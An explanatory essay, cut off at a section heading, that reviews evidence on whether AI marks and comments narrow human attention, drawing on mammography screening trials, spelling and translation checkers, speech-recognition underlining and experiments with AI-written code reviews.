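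The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced in the next two years. If every extra cancer would otherwise have surfaced in that time, the two numbers should be about the same. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would have surfaced later or never caused symptoms. Counting these cancers raises sensitivity because it adds them to both the numerator and the denominator. The position paper argues that the extra detections were mostly beneficial, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

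Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told The Straits Times (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*) that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for deaths, which take much longer to count. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that screening with this system finds at least as many cancers in total as two unaided radiologists do.

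### Sorting cases and marking places

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* distinguishes two uses of AI in screening that MASAI combined: sorting mammograms by risk and highlighting suspicious findings on the image. A mark shows the radiologist where to look, whereas a risk score applies to the whole mammogram, so a low score can reassure the radiologist about every part of it. In the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, which also used Transpara, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that the software rated low-risk.

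Sorting need not influence readers if they never learn the result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This combination performed better than the usual double reading.

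In that arrangement, AI cannot narrow the radiologists' first search, and it can add cases but not remove any. At the conference, however, radiologists might still drop a colleague's finding because the AI did not flag it. Radiologists must also still do both of the first two readings, whereas AI cut reading work by almost half in MASAI.

Evidence from routine use agrees with the trials. The European position paper cites two studies in which screening with AI found 17% and 18% more cancers than screening without it. Neither study used random assignment, so the women screened with AI may have differed from those screened without it, as in the American studies of CAD.

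### How a better total can hide a loss

Norwegian data can help interpret the interval cancers in MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports how the version of Transpara used in MASAI scored cancers in the Norwegian programme. That version gave the highest score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to 45.0% of the interval cancers.

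If the same shares applied to the women in MASAI whose mammograms radiologists read without AI, about 42 of their 93 interval cancers would have scored 10 and 51 would have scored lower. The 82 interval cancers in the AI group could have split in very different ways. The last two columns of this table are invented:

| Interval cancers | Without AI | With AI, no loss on low scores | With AI, loss on low scores |
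|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 | 42 | 31 | 18 |
| Lower score | 51 | 51 | 64 |
| Total | 93 | 82 | 82 |

In the last column, screening missed cancer in 13 more women with low scores, but the total still matches the one MASAI reported. The Norwegian shares imply that radiologists without AI would have found about 34 of the 85 low-score cancers at screening. With AI, they would have found only 21, so detection of low-score cancers would have fallen from 40% to 25% even though the programme as a whole improved.

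Researchers could tell the two columns apart by running the software on the mammograms of both groups, including those that radiologists had read without it. They would then sort all the cancers, whether found at screening or later, into marked and unmarked, and compare how often each group's radiologists found the unmarked ones. Random assignment should make the unmarked cancers about equally hard to find in both groups.

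A score alone doesn't show whether the mark was on the cancer, since a mammogram with a score of 10 may have its mark on a harmless spot. Researchers would have to check where the mark was and which spot led the radiologist to recall the woman.

Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of the marks in MASAI. If radiologists in the AI group found fewer of the low-score cancers, the reason might be that only one radiologist read each of those mammograms. Separating the two causes would require another group, in which one radiologist reads the low-score mammograms without AI and without knowing the score. Anyone redesigning the marks would need that group, though it isn't necessary for finding out only whether some women are worse off.

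### Studies of the cancers that AI misses

Recent research describes these cancers better than it describes how readers handle them. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) covers a study by Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the cancers that the AI missed were commonly small and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. The AI had classed 58% of standard digital mammograms as low-risk, and the team suggested that radiologists could read such cases more quickly. Because the missed cancers were commonly small, a delay is less dangerous on average, but they are also easier to overlook in a quick reading. Their size alone does not show how many a radiologist would have found at normal speed.

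In the Norwegian study, a newer version of Transpara gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update made the software better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but did little for the cancers they had missed, where a mark could help most. The improvement is still useful for a programme that sends low-scoring mammograms to a single reader, because fewer of the cancers found at screening now depend on that reader.

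Small numbers also make a loss in detection hard to establish. With about 85 low-score cancers in each group, as in the example from MASAI, a fall in detection from 40% to 25% would only just be statistically significant (p of about 0.03), and a fall of 10 points would be indistinguishable from chance. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women are to take part in a larger trial over three years. That trial should yield several times as many unmarked cancers as MASAI did, enough to detect a smaller loss if the researchers record where the AI placed its marks and count the unmarked cancers separately.

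## Spelling and translation checkers

Researchers who study marks on text can plant errors in advance and count the missed ones the same day, while a screening programme may wait years to learn which cancers its readers missed. Text is also closer to program code than an X-ray is, because people read both in sequence and for meaning. A mammogram reader may never look at the part of the image that contains the cancer, whereas someone correcting a letter usually reads every line and misses an error because nothing seems wrong.

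### A business letter with planted errors

Early spelling checkers ran only after a writer had finished a draft, which amounts to second-reader use. Later versions of Microsoft Word underlined suspect words as people typed. Galletta, Durcikova, Everard and Jones (2005), in *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*, tested how these underlines affected people's corrections.

Galletta and colleagues asked 65 students at an American university to correct a business letter in Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word marked, five that it did not mark, and five correct passages that it marked by mistake. One of the unmarked errors was "role-out" for "roll-out", which Word accepted because "role" is also a word. The researchers counted the errors of each kind left in each student's finished letter. They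 also divided the students into a stronger and a weaker half by their verbal scores on a university admissions test.

| Place in the letter | Weaker students with the checker on | Stronger students with the checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, marked | Left fewer errors, and caught up with the stronger students | Left fewer errors |
| Real error, unmarked | Left more errors | Left nearly twice as many errors, and did no better than the weaker students |
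| Correct text, marked | Spoiled more of it | Spoiled more of it |

The middle row is direct evidence of narrowing, because students with and without the checker read the same five unmarked errors.

The stronger students' performance fell the most, as the most discriminating mammogram readers' performance seemed to in the British trial of CAD. The students' skill scores came from tests taken before the experiment, so a lucky baseline session cannot explain the drop.

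The evidence is limited because each student faced only five unmarked errors and nothing important depended on the letter. Galletta and colleagues also do not say how they chose which students used the checker, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They attribute the loss to misplaced trust and a wish to avoid effort. But students with the checker on also had to deal with ten marks, half of them false, which may have left them less attention for the rest of the letter.

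False marks led people to introduce errors, a harm that is easy to overlook in a study of misses. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds*, note that an alerting tool can make some errors more likely and can introduce errors that people would not make without it. A student who changes a correct sentence because Word has underlined it makes the second kind of error.

Press reports of early results made the checker look worse than these findings justify. According to The Daily Northwestern (2003), 33 undergraduates proofread a letter, and those with higher verbal scores made an average of 16 errors with the checker and five without it. For those with lower scores, the averages were 17 and 12.3. These totals combine all kinds of error, so they depend on how many of each kind the researchers put in the letter. In the letter described in the 2005 article, the checker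 could help in five places and do harm in ten, but ordinary writing may contain a very different mixture.

How much narrowing matters in practice also depends on what share of errors the machine marks. Galletta and colleagues cite a test by Kies in which Word found only six of the 20 most common grammar errors. Spelling checkers also often miss confusions between words that sound alike. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, 64 college students made fewer spelling errors in their own stories when they had a spelling checker, but no fewer errors like writing "witch" for "which". The same result would occur if the checker had no effect on those errors, so it does not establish narrowing.

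### Underlined words in dictated text

A smaller experiment measured both the gain and the loss. Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, had 16 volunteers dictate short paragraphs to a computer and then click on every word it had got wrong. Each person did 20 paragraphs with doubtful words underlined in red and 20 without underlining, in varying order. The software chose which words to underline based on its estimate of how likely each was to be right. Clicking on an error corrected it at once, so typing time did not affect the results.

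| Errors corrected | Without underlining | With underlining | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the software would visibly underline | 81% | 92% | 0.001 |
| Errors it would not visibly underline | 82% | 71% | 0.085 |
| All errors | 81% | 84% | 0.39 |

Without underlining, people found the errors that would be marked and those that would be left unmarked about equally often. The unmarked errors were therefore no harder to find, unlike the unmarked cancers in most mammography studies. With underlining, the detection rate was 21 points higher for marked errors than for unmarked ones. About half of this difference arose because people found more of the marked errors, and the other half because they found fewer of the unmarked ones.

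The gain and the loss were both 11 points, so the software had to underline half the errors to break even (a coverage of 0.5). The averages in the last column of percentages imply that it underlined roughly 60%, enough for a small net gain.

The loss on unmarked errors was not statistically significant, although Vertanen and Kristensson treat it as the probable reason why underlining brought no clear overall benefit. The software got 8.5% of words wrong, so each person had about 34 errors to find in each condition's 20 paragraphs, which totalled about 400 words. About 13 of these errors had no visible mark, so a fall of 11 points is small in absolute terms, at one or two more misses per person. Sixteen people are too few to establish a loss of that size, but the result from the business letter was in the same direction.

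A newer experiment with better speech recognition, reported in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), also found no overall benefit. In it, 36 German speakers each corrected three transcripts while listening to recordings they could not replay. One transcript had no marks, one had about 4% of the words underlined, and one had 13% to 21% underlined. Participants reduced the error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance.

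With the lighter underlining, the odds that people changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was marked, but they made about as many corrections in total as they did unaided. The marks may have led them to correct more of the marked errors and miss more of the unmarked ones. Or the marked errors may have been easier to notice, and the marks made no difference to either kind. Kuhn and colleagues did not report how often people corrected each group of errors without marks, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

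With the heavier underlining, participants were not significantly more likely to change marked errors than unmarked ones. They seem to have stopped paying attention to the marks, and seven said they had begun to ignore them. A designer who marks more words to catch more errors may therefore lose the benefit of the correct marks.

### Professional translators with highlighted words

Students correcting a letter may be less careful than people who edit text for a living. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied professional translators who corrected machine translations from English, 12 of them working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. All worked on the same 51 documents, about 6,800 words of social media posts and medical abstracts. The researchers first timed the translators on a practice task, then randomly assigned one fast, one medium and one slow translator in each language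 to each of four conditions:

- no highlighted words;
- highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed beforehand, a best case that no automatic system could be expected to match;
- highlights from XCOMET, a model that had learned to recognise translation errors from examples annotated by people;
- highlights where the translation model itself was uncertain, which the researchers estimated by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much the probabilities of its words varied over 10 runs.

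Highlights covered between 12% and 20% of the text. Depending on the group, between about a fifth and a half of the characters that translators changed were inside highlights, and the rest were outside. To find out whether the highlights had influenced these choices, Sarti and colleagues laid each set of highlights over the same documents as edited by the translators who had seen none. Their published figures imply the following:

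| Language and source of highlights | Text changed inside highlights, shown / not shown | Text changed outside highlights, shown / not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, other translators | 37% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Italian, XCOMET | 28% / 14% | 14% / 4% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% / 11% | 11% / 4% |
| Dutch, other translators | 26% / 28% | 6% / 11% |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 24% / 28% | 7% / 12% |
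| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% / 22% | 8% / 12% |

Italian translators who saw highlights changed more text than those who didn't, both inside and outside the highlights. Dutch translators who saw highlights changed the highlighted text about as much as colleagues who couldn't see them, but changed the rest only about 55% to 65% as much. Narrowed attention to the highlighted text would produce the Dutch pattern. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may help explain why the Italian and Dutch results differed.

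The Dutch difference may have a simpler cause, because only three Dutch translators worked without highlights and one of them edited unusually heavily. This medium-speed translator changed 32% of the social media text, whereas the averages for each speed imply about 12% for the medium-speed Dutch translators with highlights. The fast and slow translators without highlights changed about as much of it as their counterparts with highlights. The same person also accounts for the difference on medical texts. The comparison therefore reflects one translator's thoroughness, or perhaps fussiness, more than any effect of highlights. The Italian increase is somewhat more convincing, because it appeared at all three speeds.

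Highlights did not make translators consistently faster. About two-thirds of those who had them were slower on medical texts than in a later task without highlights, and some took twice as long. The same proportion were faster on social media posts. Differences between individuals mattered more than the type of highlight.

### Fewer edits or more misses?

An edit may correct an error, replace one acceptable phrase with another, or make the translation worse. To measure quality, Sarti and colleagues had other translators look for errors in a random sample of 148 segments, most of them a sentence or so long. The average number of errors they found was:

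| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with highlights from other translators | 44 | 120 |
| Edited with highlights from XCOMET | 99 | 134 |
| Edited with highlights from model uncertainty | 119 | 84 |

No source of highlights helped in both languages. The Dutch translators who saw highlights based on model uncertainty changed less text outside the highlights than the group without any, but still left fewer errors overall. Less editing outside highlights is therefore poor evidence that people missed more errors there.

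*QE4PE* includes a small test in which the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing "no". Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, while the groups with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. Yet most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how marks affect them.

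The highlights based on model uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors, so they provide no test of narrowing. XCOMET left three of the errors unmarked in both languages. Six translators per condition, three in each language, had the chance to correct each one:

| Planted error that XCOMET left unmarked | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with XCOMET highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Added words | 100% | 50% |
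| Wrong acronym in one document | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong acronym in another document | 0% | 25% |

The added words suggest narrowing, but the acronyms suggest the opposite. The averages for the three errors are 39% without highlights and 36% with them. Translators may have found the last acronym because XCOMET highlighted, in Italian, a second wrong one in the same segment. A mark can lead people to read the surrounding sentence more carefully and find an unmarked error they would otherwise have missed. The same could happen with two bugs in neighbouring lines of code.

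Translators did not always correct errors that were correctly highlighted. When the researchers removed the "no" from "no significant differences", only two of the six translators with uncertainty highlights restored it, although the place was highlighted in both languages. Three of the six without highlights restored it. The sentence still read naturally without the word, so translators could see the error only by comparing the translation with the English. A missing check in a program is hard to spot for the same reason.

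The business-letter study provides better evidence on narrowing than *QE4PE*, despite its less experienced participants, because Galletta and colleagues counted how many known errors participants missed. In *QE4PE*, Sarti and colleagues studied professionals working on realistic documents, but mostly measured how much they changed the text. The number of comments a code reviewer writes is a similarly indirect measure, which matters for the experiment with AI-written reviews in the next section. Researchers could plant errors in realistic documents and compare professionals who see no marks with others who see marks on a random half of the errors.

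## Code review that starts from an AI-written review

An AI reviewer's comments contain more information than a box on a mammogram or an underlined word, because each names a supposed problem and often explains it. But the human reviewer has to read them and check whether they are right. In an experiment much like the CAD trials, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) asked 29 experienced developers to review small programs with and without an AI-written review, and counted how many planted faults the developers reported.

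### The same programs in three conditions

The team prepared six programs, including a stopwatch, a maze generator and a game of tic-tac-toe, in each of two programming languages. The 12 versions were 75 to 528 lines long, and the team planted 48 issues in them, one to seven in each. Some issues were bugs, such as a conversion to hexadecimal numbers that used base 8 instead of 16. Most were problems that make a program harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that no longer matched it, because reviewers mostly find these in practice. The team avoided very obvious bugs, such as those that crash the program.

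Each developer was to review three different programs, one in each condition:

- with no aid;
- with a review by GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT Plus;
- with a complete review that pointed out every seeded issue, which the team wrote and ChatGPT rephrased, and which the developers believed a machine had produced.

Developers had the AI comments from the start, so this was concurrent use. They could keep, change or delete the comments and add their own. The developers had 11.4 years of programming experience on average, and all but three had taken part in code review before.

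Some developers didn't finish all three reviews, so the team selected 72 reviews, 24 per condition, so that each condition covered the same programs equally often. Reviewers with and without an AI review faced the same seeded issues, although different people reviewed a given program in each condition.

### More issues reported, on fewer lines

| Measure | No aid | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
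|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of seeded issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines with a comment, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
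| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues. The counts in the table give 81%, probably because reviewers discarded more from the longer reviews, which listed up to 14 issues.

Their final reviews contained about four more issues than those of unaided reviewers, but no larger share of the seeded ones. To check whether the extra issues were worth reporting, the team had two other developers rate issues from 1 (not essential to fix) to 3 (a reason to block the code). The seeded issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues from unaided reviewers 1.8, and the additional issues from GPT-4 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the small difference between the last two averages means little. The clearer finding is that GPT-4 added many minor issues while missing more than half of the seeded ones, including the hexadecimal bug.

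Tufano and colleagues conclude from the line counts that reviewers mostly focused on the places the AI review pointed to, but the counts are weaker evidence of narrowing than they appear. The average reviewer did not comment on significantly fewer lines with an AI review than without one. The total number of distinct lines fell because different reviewers commented on more of the same lines, and some of that overlap was automatic, since everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help started from the same review.

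The fall from 484 lines to 371 doesn't measure how much less people searched, because reviewers who keep the same AI comments comment on more of the same lines. Suppose two people each comment on 20 lines. If they work without the AI review and have two lines in common, they cover 38 lines together. If they both keep the AI's comments on the same 10 lines, they cover at most 30, even if each searches the rest of the program as carefully as before.

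The overlap could still matter to a team that has two people review each change. A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, as in double reading of mammograms, but two reviewers who start from the same comments may each catch less of what the other missed.

Reviewers given an AI review took longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers given the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote everything themselves. The team discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements because of apparent errors, but there is still no sign that the AI comments saved time.

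Confidence did not differ significantly either, although people with the complete review reported nearly all the seeded issues and the others typically reported half. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how much they have missed.

### What happened to the issues GPT-4 left out

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded issues on average, and unaided reviewers found a median of 50%. If people and GPT-4 had found issues independently, and reviewers had kept every correct comment, they would have reported

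0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

or 71% of the seeded issues. They reported only 50%, so they can have found few of the issues that GPT-4 had left out. If they kept all of its correct comments, the share they found was

(0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 0.14

If they kept only 89% of the correct comments, it was

(0.50 − 0.89 × 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 0.22

The lower figure is probably more accurate. Reviewers with the complete review kept nearly all the seeded issues, which suggests that they mostly deleted GPT-4's weaker comments.

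The detection rate of 14% to 22% is not directly comparable with the 50% rate, because the 50% applies to all the seeded issues, and the ones GPT-4 left out may have been harder than average. Tufano and colleagues do not report b₀, the share of the left-out issues that unaided reviewers found.

The overall results do limit what b₀ could have been. Reviewers found the same share of seeded issues with GPT-4's review as without it, so if they found more of the issues it listed, they must have found fewer of the others. The missing figure therefore depends on how many of the listed issues people would have found alone:

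| Listed issues found unaided (assumed) | Omitted issues found unaided (implied) | Omitted issues found with GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 14% to 22% |
| 70% | 36% | 14% to 22% |
| 90% | 21% | 14% to 22% |
| 100% | 14% | 14% to 22% |

Some narrowing seems more likely than none. There was none only if unaided reviewers found about 90% or more of the issues on GPT-4's list. People and software may well both notice obvious problems, but unaided reviewers found half of the issues overall, so to reach 90% they would have had to find nearly everything GPT-4 found and very little else.

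The team has published its list of seeded issues and the reviews GPT-4 wrote. With a record of which issues each unaided reviewer reported, a reader could replace the assumed figures with a count. The count would be small, since 24 reviews with an average of four seeded issues give only about 56 chances to find an issue that GPT-4 missed.

### Reasons for doubt

The calculation mixes an average (GPT-4's 42%) with a median (the reviewers' 50%), and the two can differ considerably when programs have so few issues. In a program with one seeded issue, a reviewer can score only 0% or 100%.

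A regression by Tufano and colleagues avoids this problem by treating each seeded issue separately and adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the reviewer's experience. The estimated odds of finding an issue are the same with GPT-4's review as without it (odds ratio 1.00). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.98, so a reviewer who finds 50% of issues unaided could find anywhere from 33% to 66% with GPT-4's review.

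At 66%, reviewers would have found between 42% and 50% of the issues GPT-4 had left out, and there might have been little or no narrowing. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the regression doesn't account for the same person having judged several issues. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small and call for replications.

The results from the complete review point the other way. That review contained only the seeded issues, so anything else reviewers reported was their own find. Reviewers who started from it reported 9.6 issues on average, including 4.0 kept from the review, so they added 5.6. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7, about two of which would have been seeded, leaving 5.7. Judging by these rough averages, people given a complete and correct list reported about as many other issues as people with no list.

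The same calculation doesn't work for GPT-4's review. Reviewers who started from it added about 4.7 issues, fewer than the 7.7 that unaided reviewers reported, but the 7.7 would include some issues already on GPT-4's list.

The complete review was less than half as long as GPT-4's, and all its comments were correct, so it may have left people with more attention for the rest of the program. Another possibility is that the other issues they reported were easy to spot, while the seeded ones required careful reading, which people skip when a review already looks thorough. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

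In this experiment, reviewers found as many seeded issues with GPT-4's review as without it, along with more minor ones, though they gained much less than they could have from combining their own finds with the machine's. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes an earlier experiment, apparently this one, as showing that an AI-written starting point is counterproductive.

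Several features of ordinary code review were also missing:

- The team recorded which files people opened and what they wrote, but not where they looked. A line without a comment may be one that the reviewer read carefully and thought was fine. Eye tracking is possible in code review, and *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an experiment that used it with 32 people.
- Developers reviewed whole programs rather than a pull request, where the reviewer must compare old and new code and think about effects elsewhere.
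- The longest program had 528 lines, and none required special knowledge. Large changes give reviewers more to skip.
- The reviewers had not used AI review tools before. People who work with one for months may learn which faults it tends to miss, or may stop checking it.

### AI reviewers in 2026

The 42% figure is for GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced. It worked from a single request and could not run the program. Current AI reviewers are agents that can search the whole code base and run parts of it before they comment. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects.

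Each task was a real pull request with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half the tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half, it was discovered only afterwards. The agents did not know there was a bug to find. A panel of three language models judged whether any of an agent's five most important comments described the bug.

| Model | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs that came to light after merging | Average |
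|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

The best average rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because the tasks were larger and contained only bugs. They also don't measure how many of the agents' other comments were wrong.

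The benchmark allows a rough estimate of the figure missing from the 2024 experiment, the share of issues left out by GPT-4 that unaided reviewers would have found. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly the same coverage on the benchmark as GPT-4 had in the experiment. Human reviewers had caught 62% of the bugs it caught and 39% of those it missed, so people and software tended to find the same bugs, though the overlap was far from complete. If the overlap was similar in the 2024 experiment, unaided reviewers would have found about 41% of the issues GPT-4 left out, compared with 14% to 22% for those who started from its review. Because the bugs, programs and reviewers all differed, this is only a hint that starting from GPT-4's review narrowed what reviewers found.

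### How higher coverage changes the balance

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They combined the bugs the agent caught with the ones the original reviewers had caught, but did not test people reviewing code with the agent's comments. The calculation assumes that the original reviewers would have done just as well with those comments in front of them.

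The same data show how much could be lost if that assumption is wrong. Out of 100 bugs, 50 are ones that people caught. The agent also catches about 40 of these, and another 32 that people missed. Only the remaining 10, which people caught and the agent did not, are at risk from narrowing:

| Reviewers' behaviour with the agent's comments | Bugs caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No agent | 50 |
| They still find all 10 | 82 |
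| They find 14% of everything the agent missed, as perhaps in 2024 | 76 |
| They find nothing the agent missed | 72 |

Even in the last row, reviewers catch more bugs than they would without the agent, as long as they keep its correct comments. This follows from the accounting formula whenever machine coverage is higher than the share of bugs that people find alone. In the 2024 experiment, machine coverage was lower than that share (42% against 50%), so reviewers who relied entirely on GPT-4 would have found fewer issues than unaided reviewers.

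However, the figure for human reviewers is 50 because Yang and colleagues built the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs caught before and after merging. They found a similar balance in the projects they searched, but a team with unusually careful reviewers may catch far more than half of its bugs before merging. That team would have more to lose if AI-written reviews made its reviewers miss unmarked bugs.

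Coverage also varies widely. On 800 further tasks from two large company code bases, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Agents are much better at finding bugs that are visible in the changed lines, and only 23% of bugs in the company code were visible there, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Agents also do worse on large changes and on changes that mix several kinds of file. In a company code base where an agent catches about half the bugs, the balance may be closer to that of 2024.

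Agents miss some kinds of problems more than others. Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. If people leave the search to the agent, a team may catch more serious bugs this month but have code that is harder to change in a few years. The team would not see this in its count of bugs caught for a long time.

### Comments near the bug and comments that approve it

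In mammography, readers' detection of cancer seemed to fall more when a film had no marks than when it had a mark in the wrong place. Both situations arise in code review. Across the six leading models that Yang and colleagues analysed, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. A human reviewer would therefore see a comment on the right file that missed the bug in roughly a quarter of runs, and no comment on that file in about a fifth.

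A misplaced comment may bring the reviewer close enough to notice the bug, or it may make the reviewer think the agent has already checked the file. Tufano and colleagues did not report separate results for issues near GPT-4's comments and issues far from them, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

An AI review can also state that faulty code is correct, which a CAD mark cannot do. Yang and colleagues describe a task from the Selenium project in which every model judged a faulty condition correct because a code comment and the change description both described it as working as intended. In another task they describe, Claude Opus 5 cited the faulty line as an example of correct code while checking other parts of the same file.

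Such a statement resembles the wrong BI-RADS categories in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, except that it comes with reasons. One of GPT-4's comments in the 2024 experiment included the phrase "the logic is sound". A reviewer who reads that might check the code less carefully than if there were no comment. This is conjecture, but designers could easily avoid the risk by having the software comment only on problems.

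### First, last or on request

Tufano and colleagues advise reviewers to inspect the code themselves before reading the AI review. They expect this to uncover additional issues but not to save time. The advice is sensible, but their study did not test it, because none of its three conditions had reviewers inspect the code before seeing an AI review.

In the image experiments, showing the marks late was better only when the machine often failed. GPT-4 missed more than half of the seeded issues, which is a reason to show its review last. That reason is weaker for an agent that catches 72% of bugs. However, a code comment explains the problem, and a developer can test the claim by running the program, so reviewers may accept a correct comment more readily than Kunar's participants accepted a late red box.

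Developers' preferences suggest the opposite. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten staff members at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two of the company's pull requests. For one, an AI assistant supplied a summary and a list of possible problems before they began, while for the other it only answered questions. The assistant used OpenAI's o4-mini model and could search the changes, the surrounding code and the description of the required feature. The researchers rotated which pull request was paired with which version.

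They chose the on-request version partly because Tufano and colleagues found that AI comments can draw reviewers away from other code. Most participants still preferred the AI to review first, especially for large pull requests or unfamiliar code. Those who preferred to ask questions tended to do so for code they knew well.

One participant said of the suggested improvements, "maybe I could miss something else, because I would focus on those". Another thought that a team missing ten issues today might miss two with such a tool. The experiment cannot show who was right, because the researchers recorded opinions and behaviour but did not count the faults people found or missed. The translators in *QE4PE* showed that opinions are a weak substitute for such a count.

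Reviewers' preference for help with large changes is understandable, but agents miss more bugs in them. Reviewers may also be least able to catch those bugs when the change is large and the code unfamiliar, though they would probably find few of them unaided either. One WirelessCar participant expected the greatest benefit for colleagues who skim a change and approve it. Those colleagues also have the least to lose from narrowing.

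Another experiment may provide better evidence on AI help that reviewers request. Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have invited people who know Java to do two code reviews with a built-in AI system they can use as they see fit. But participants who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so a fair test of narrowing would still need a group without access to AI.

Two participants at WirelessCar suggested other arrangements. One wanted to look for problems first and then ask the AI whether there were any more, much as Tufano and colleagues recommend. The other thought the AI review would be more useful to the programmer, before a colleague sees the code. The programmer could then fix what the AI finds, and no AI comments would distract the reviewer. But the remaining bugs would be rarer and, judging by the benchmark, harder to see in the changed lines. If the reviewer knew that an AI had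 already checked the code, the absence of comments might reassure them, as unmarked films reassured mammogram readers.

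## Earlier comments, labelled code and marked lines

The main evidence against narrowing in code review comes from an experiment with a comment that appeared to be from a colleague. Most review tools let reviewers see what others have already written about a change. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether such a comment distracts the next reviewer from other bugs. They expected availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, to make reviewers find more bugs of the type they had just read about and fewer of other types.

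### A colleague's comment on one bug

The 85 participants each reviewed one of two short Java changes in a browser tool that looked like Gerrit, a common review system. About two-thirds were working programmers, and 73% had at least three years of professional experience. The tool randomly assigned some participants to see an earlier comment.

Each change contained three seeded bugs, two of one type and one of another. The researchers wrote a comment pointing out one of the two matching bugs and presented it as a previous reviewer's. They asked participants to find as many bugs as possible in as little time as possible, and to ignore style and design.

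The comment on the first change warned that a method would fail if another part of the program passed it null, Java's value for a missing object. Reviewers seldom look for this because they assume the other part of the program already checks for null. The comment on the second change was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returned a wrong result.

| Bug that the comment did not mention | Found with the comment | Found without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
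|---|---|---|---|
| First change, same type (null value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.19 (2.19 to 67.94) |
| First change, other type (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.00) |
| Second change, same type (corner case) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54 to 5.81) |
| Second change, other type (null value) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.64) |

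All four rows are about unmarked faults, meaning bugs other than the one the comment pointed to. Only the first difference is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of narrowing, since a comment on one null value led many reviewers to find another.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that earlier comments remind reviewers of bugs they tend to forget, without distracting them from the rest. There is good evidence that comments can act as reminders. Reviewers who had not seen the comment explained that they had concentrated on the program's logic, or that they do not normally check for null values. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since at the lower end of the interval the comment would raise detection only from 12% to about 23%. A comment about corner cases, which reviewers already look for, brought no clear benefit.

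### How much harm the numbers allow

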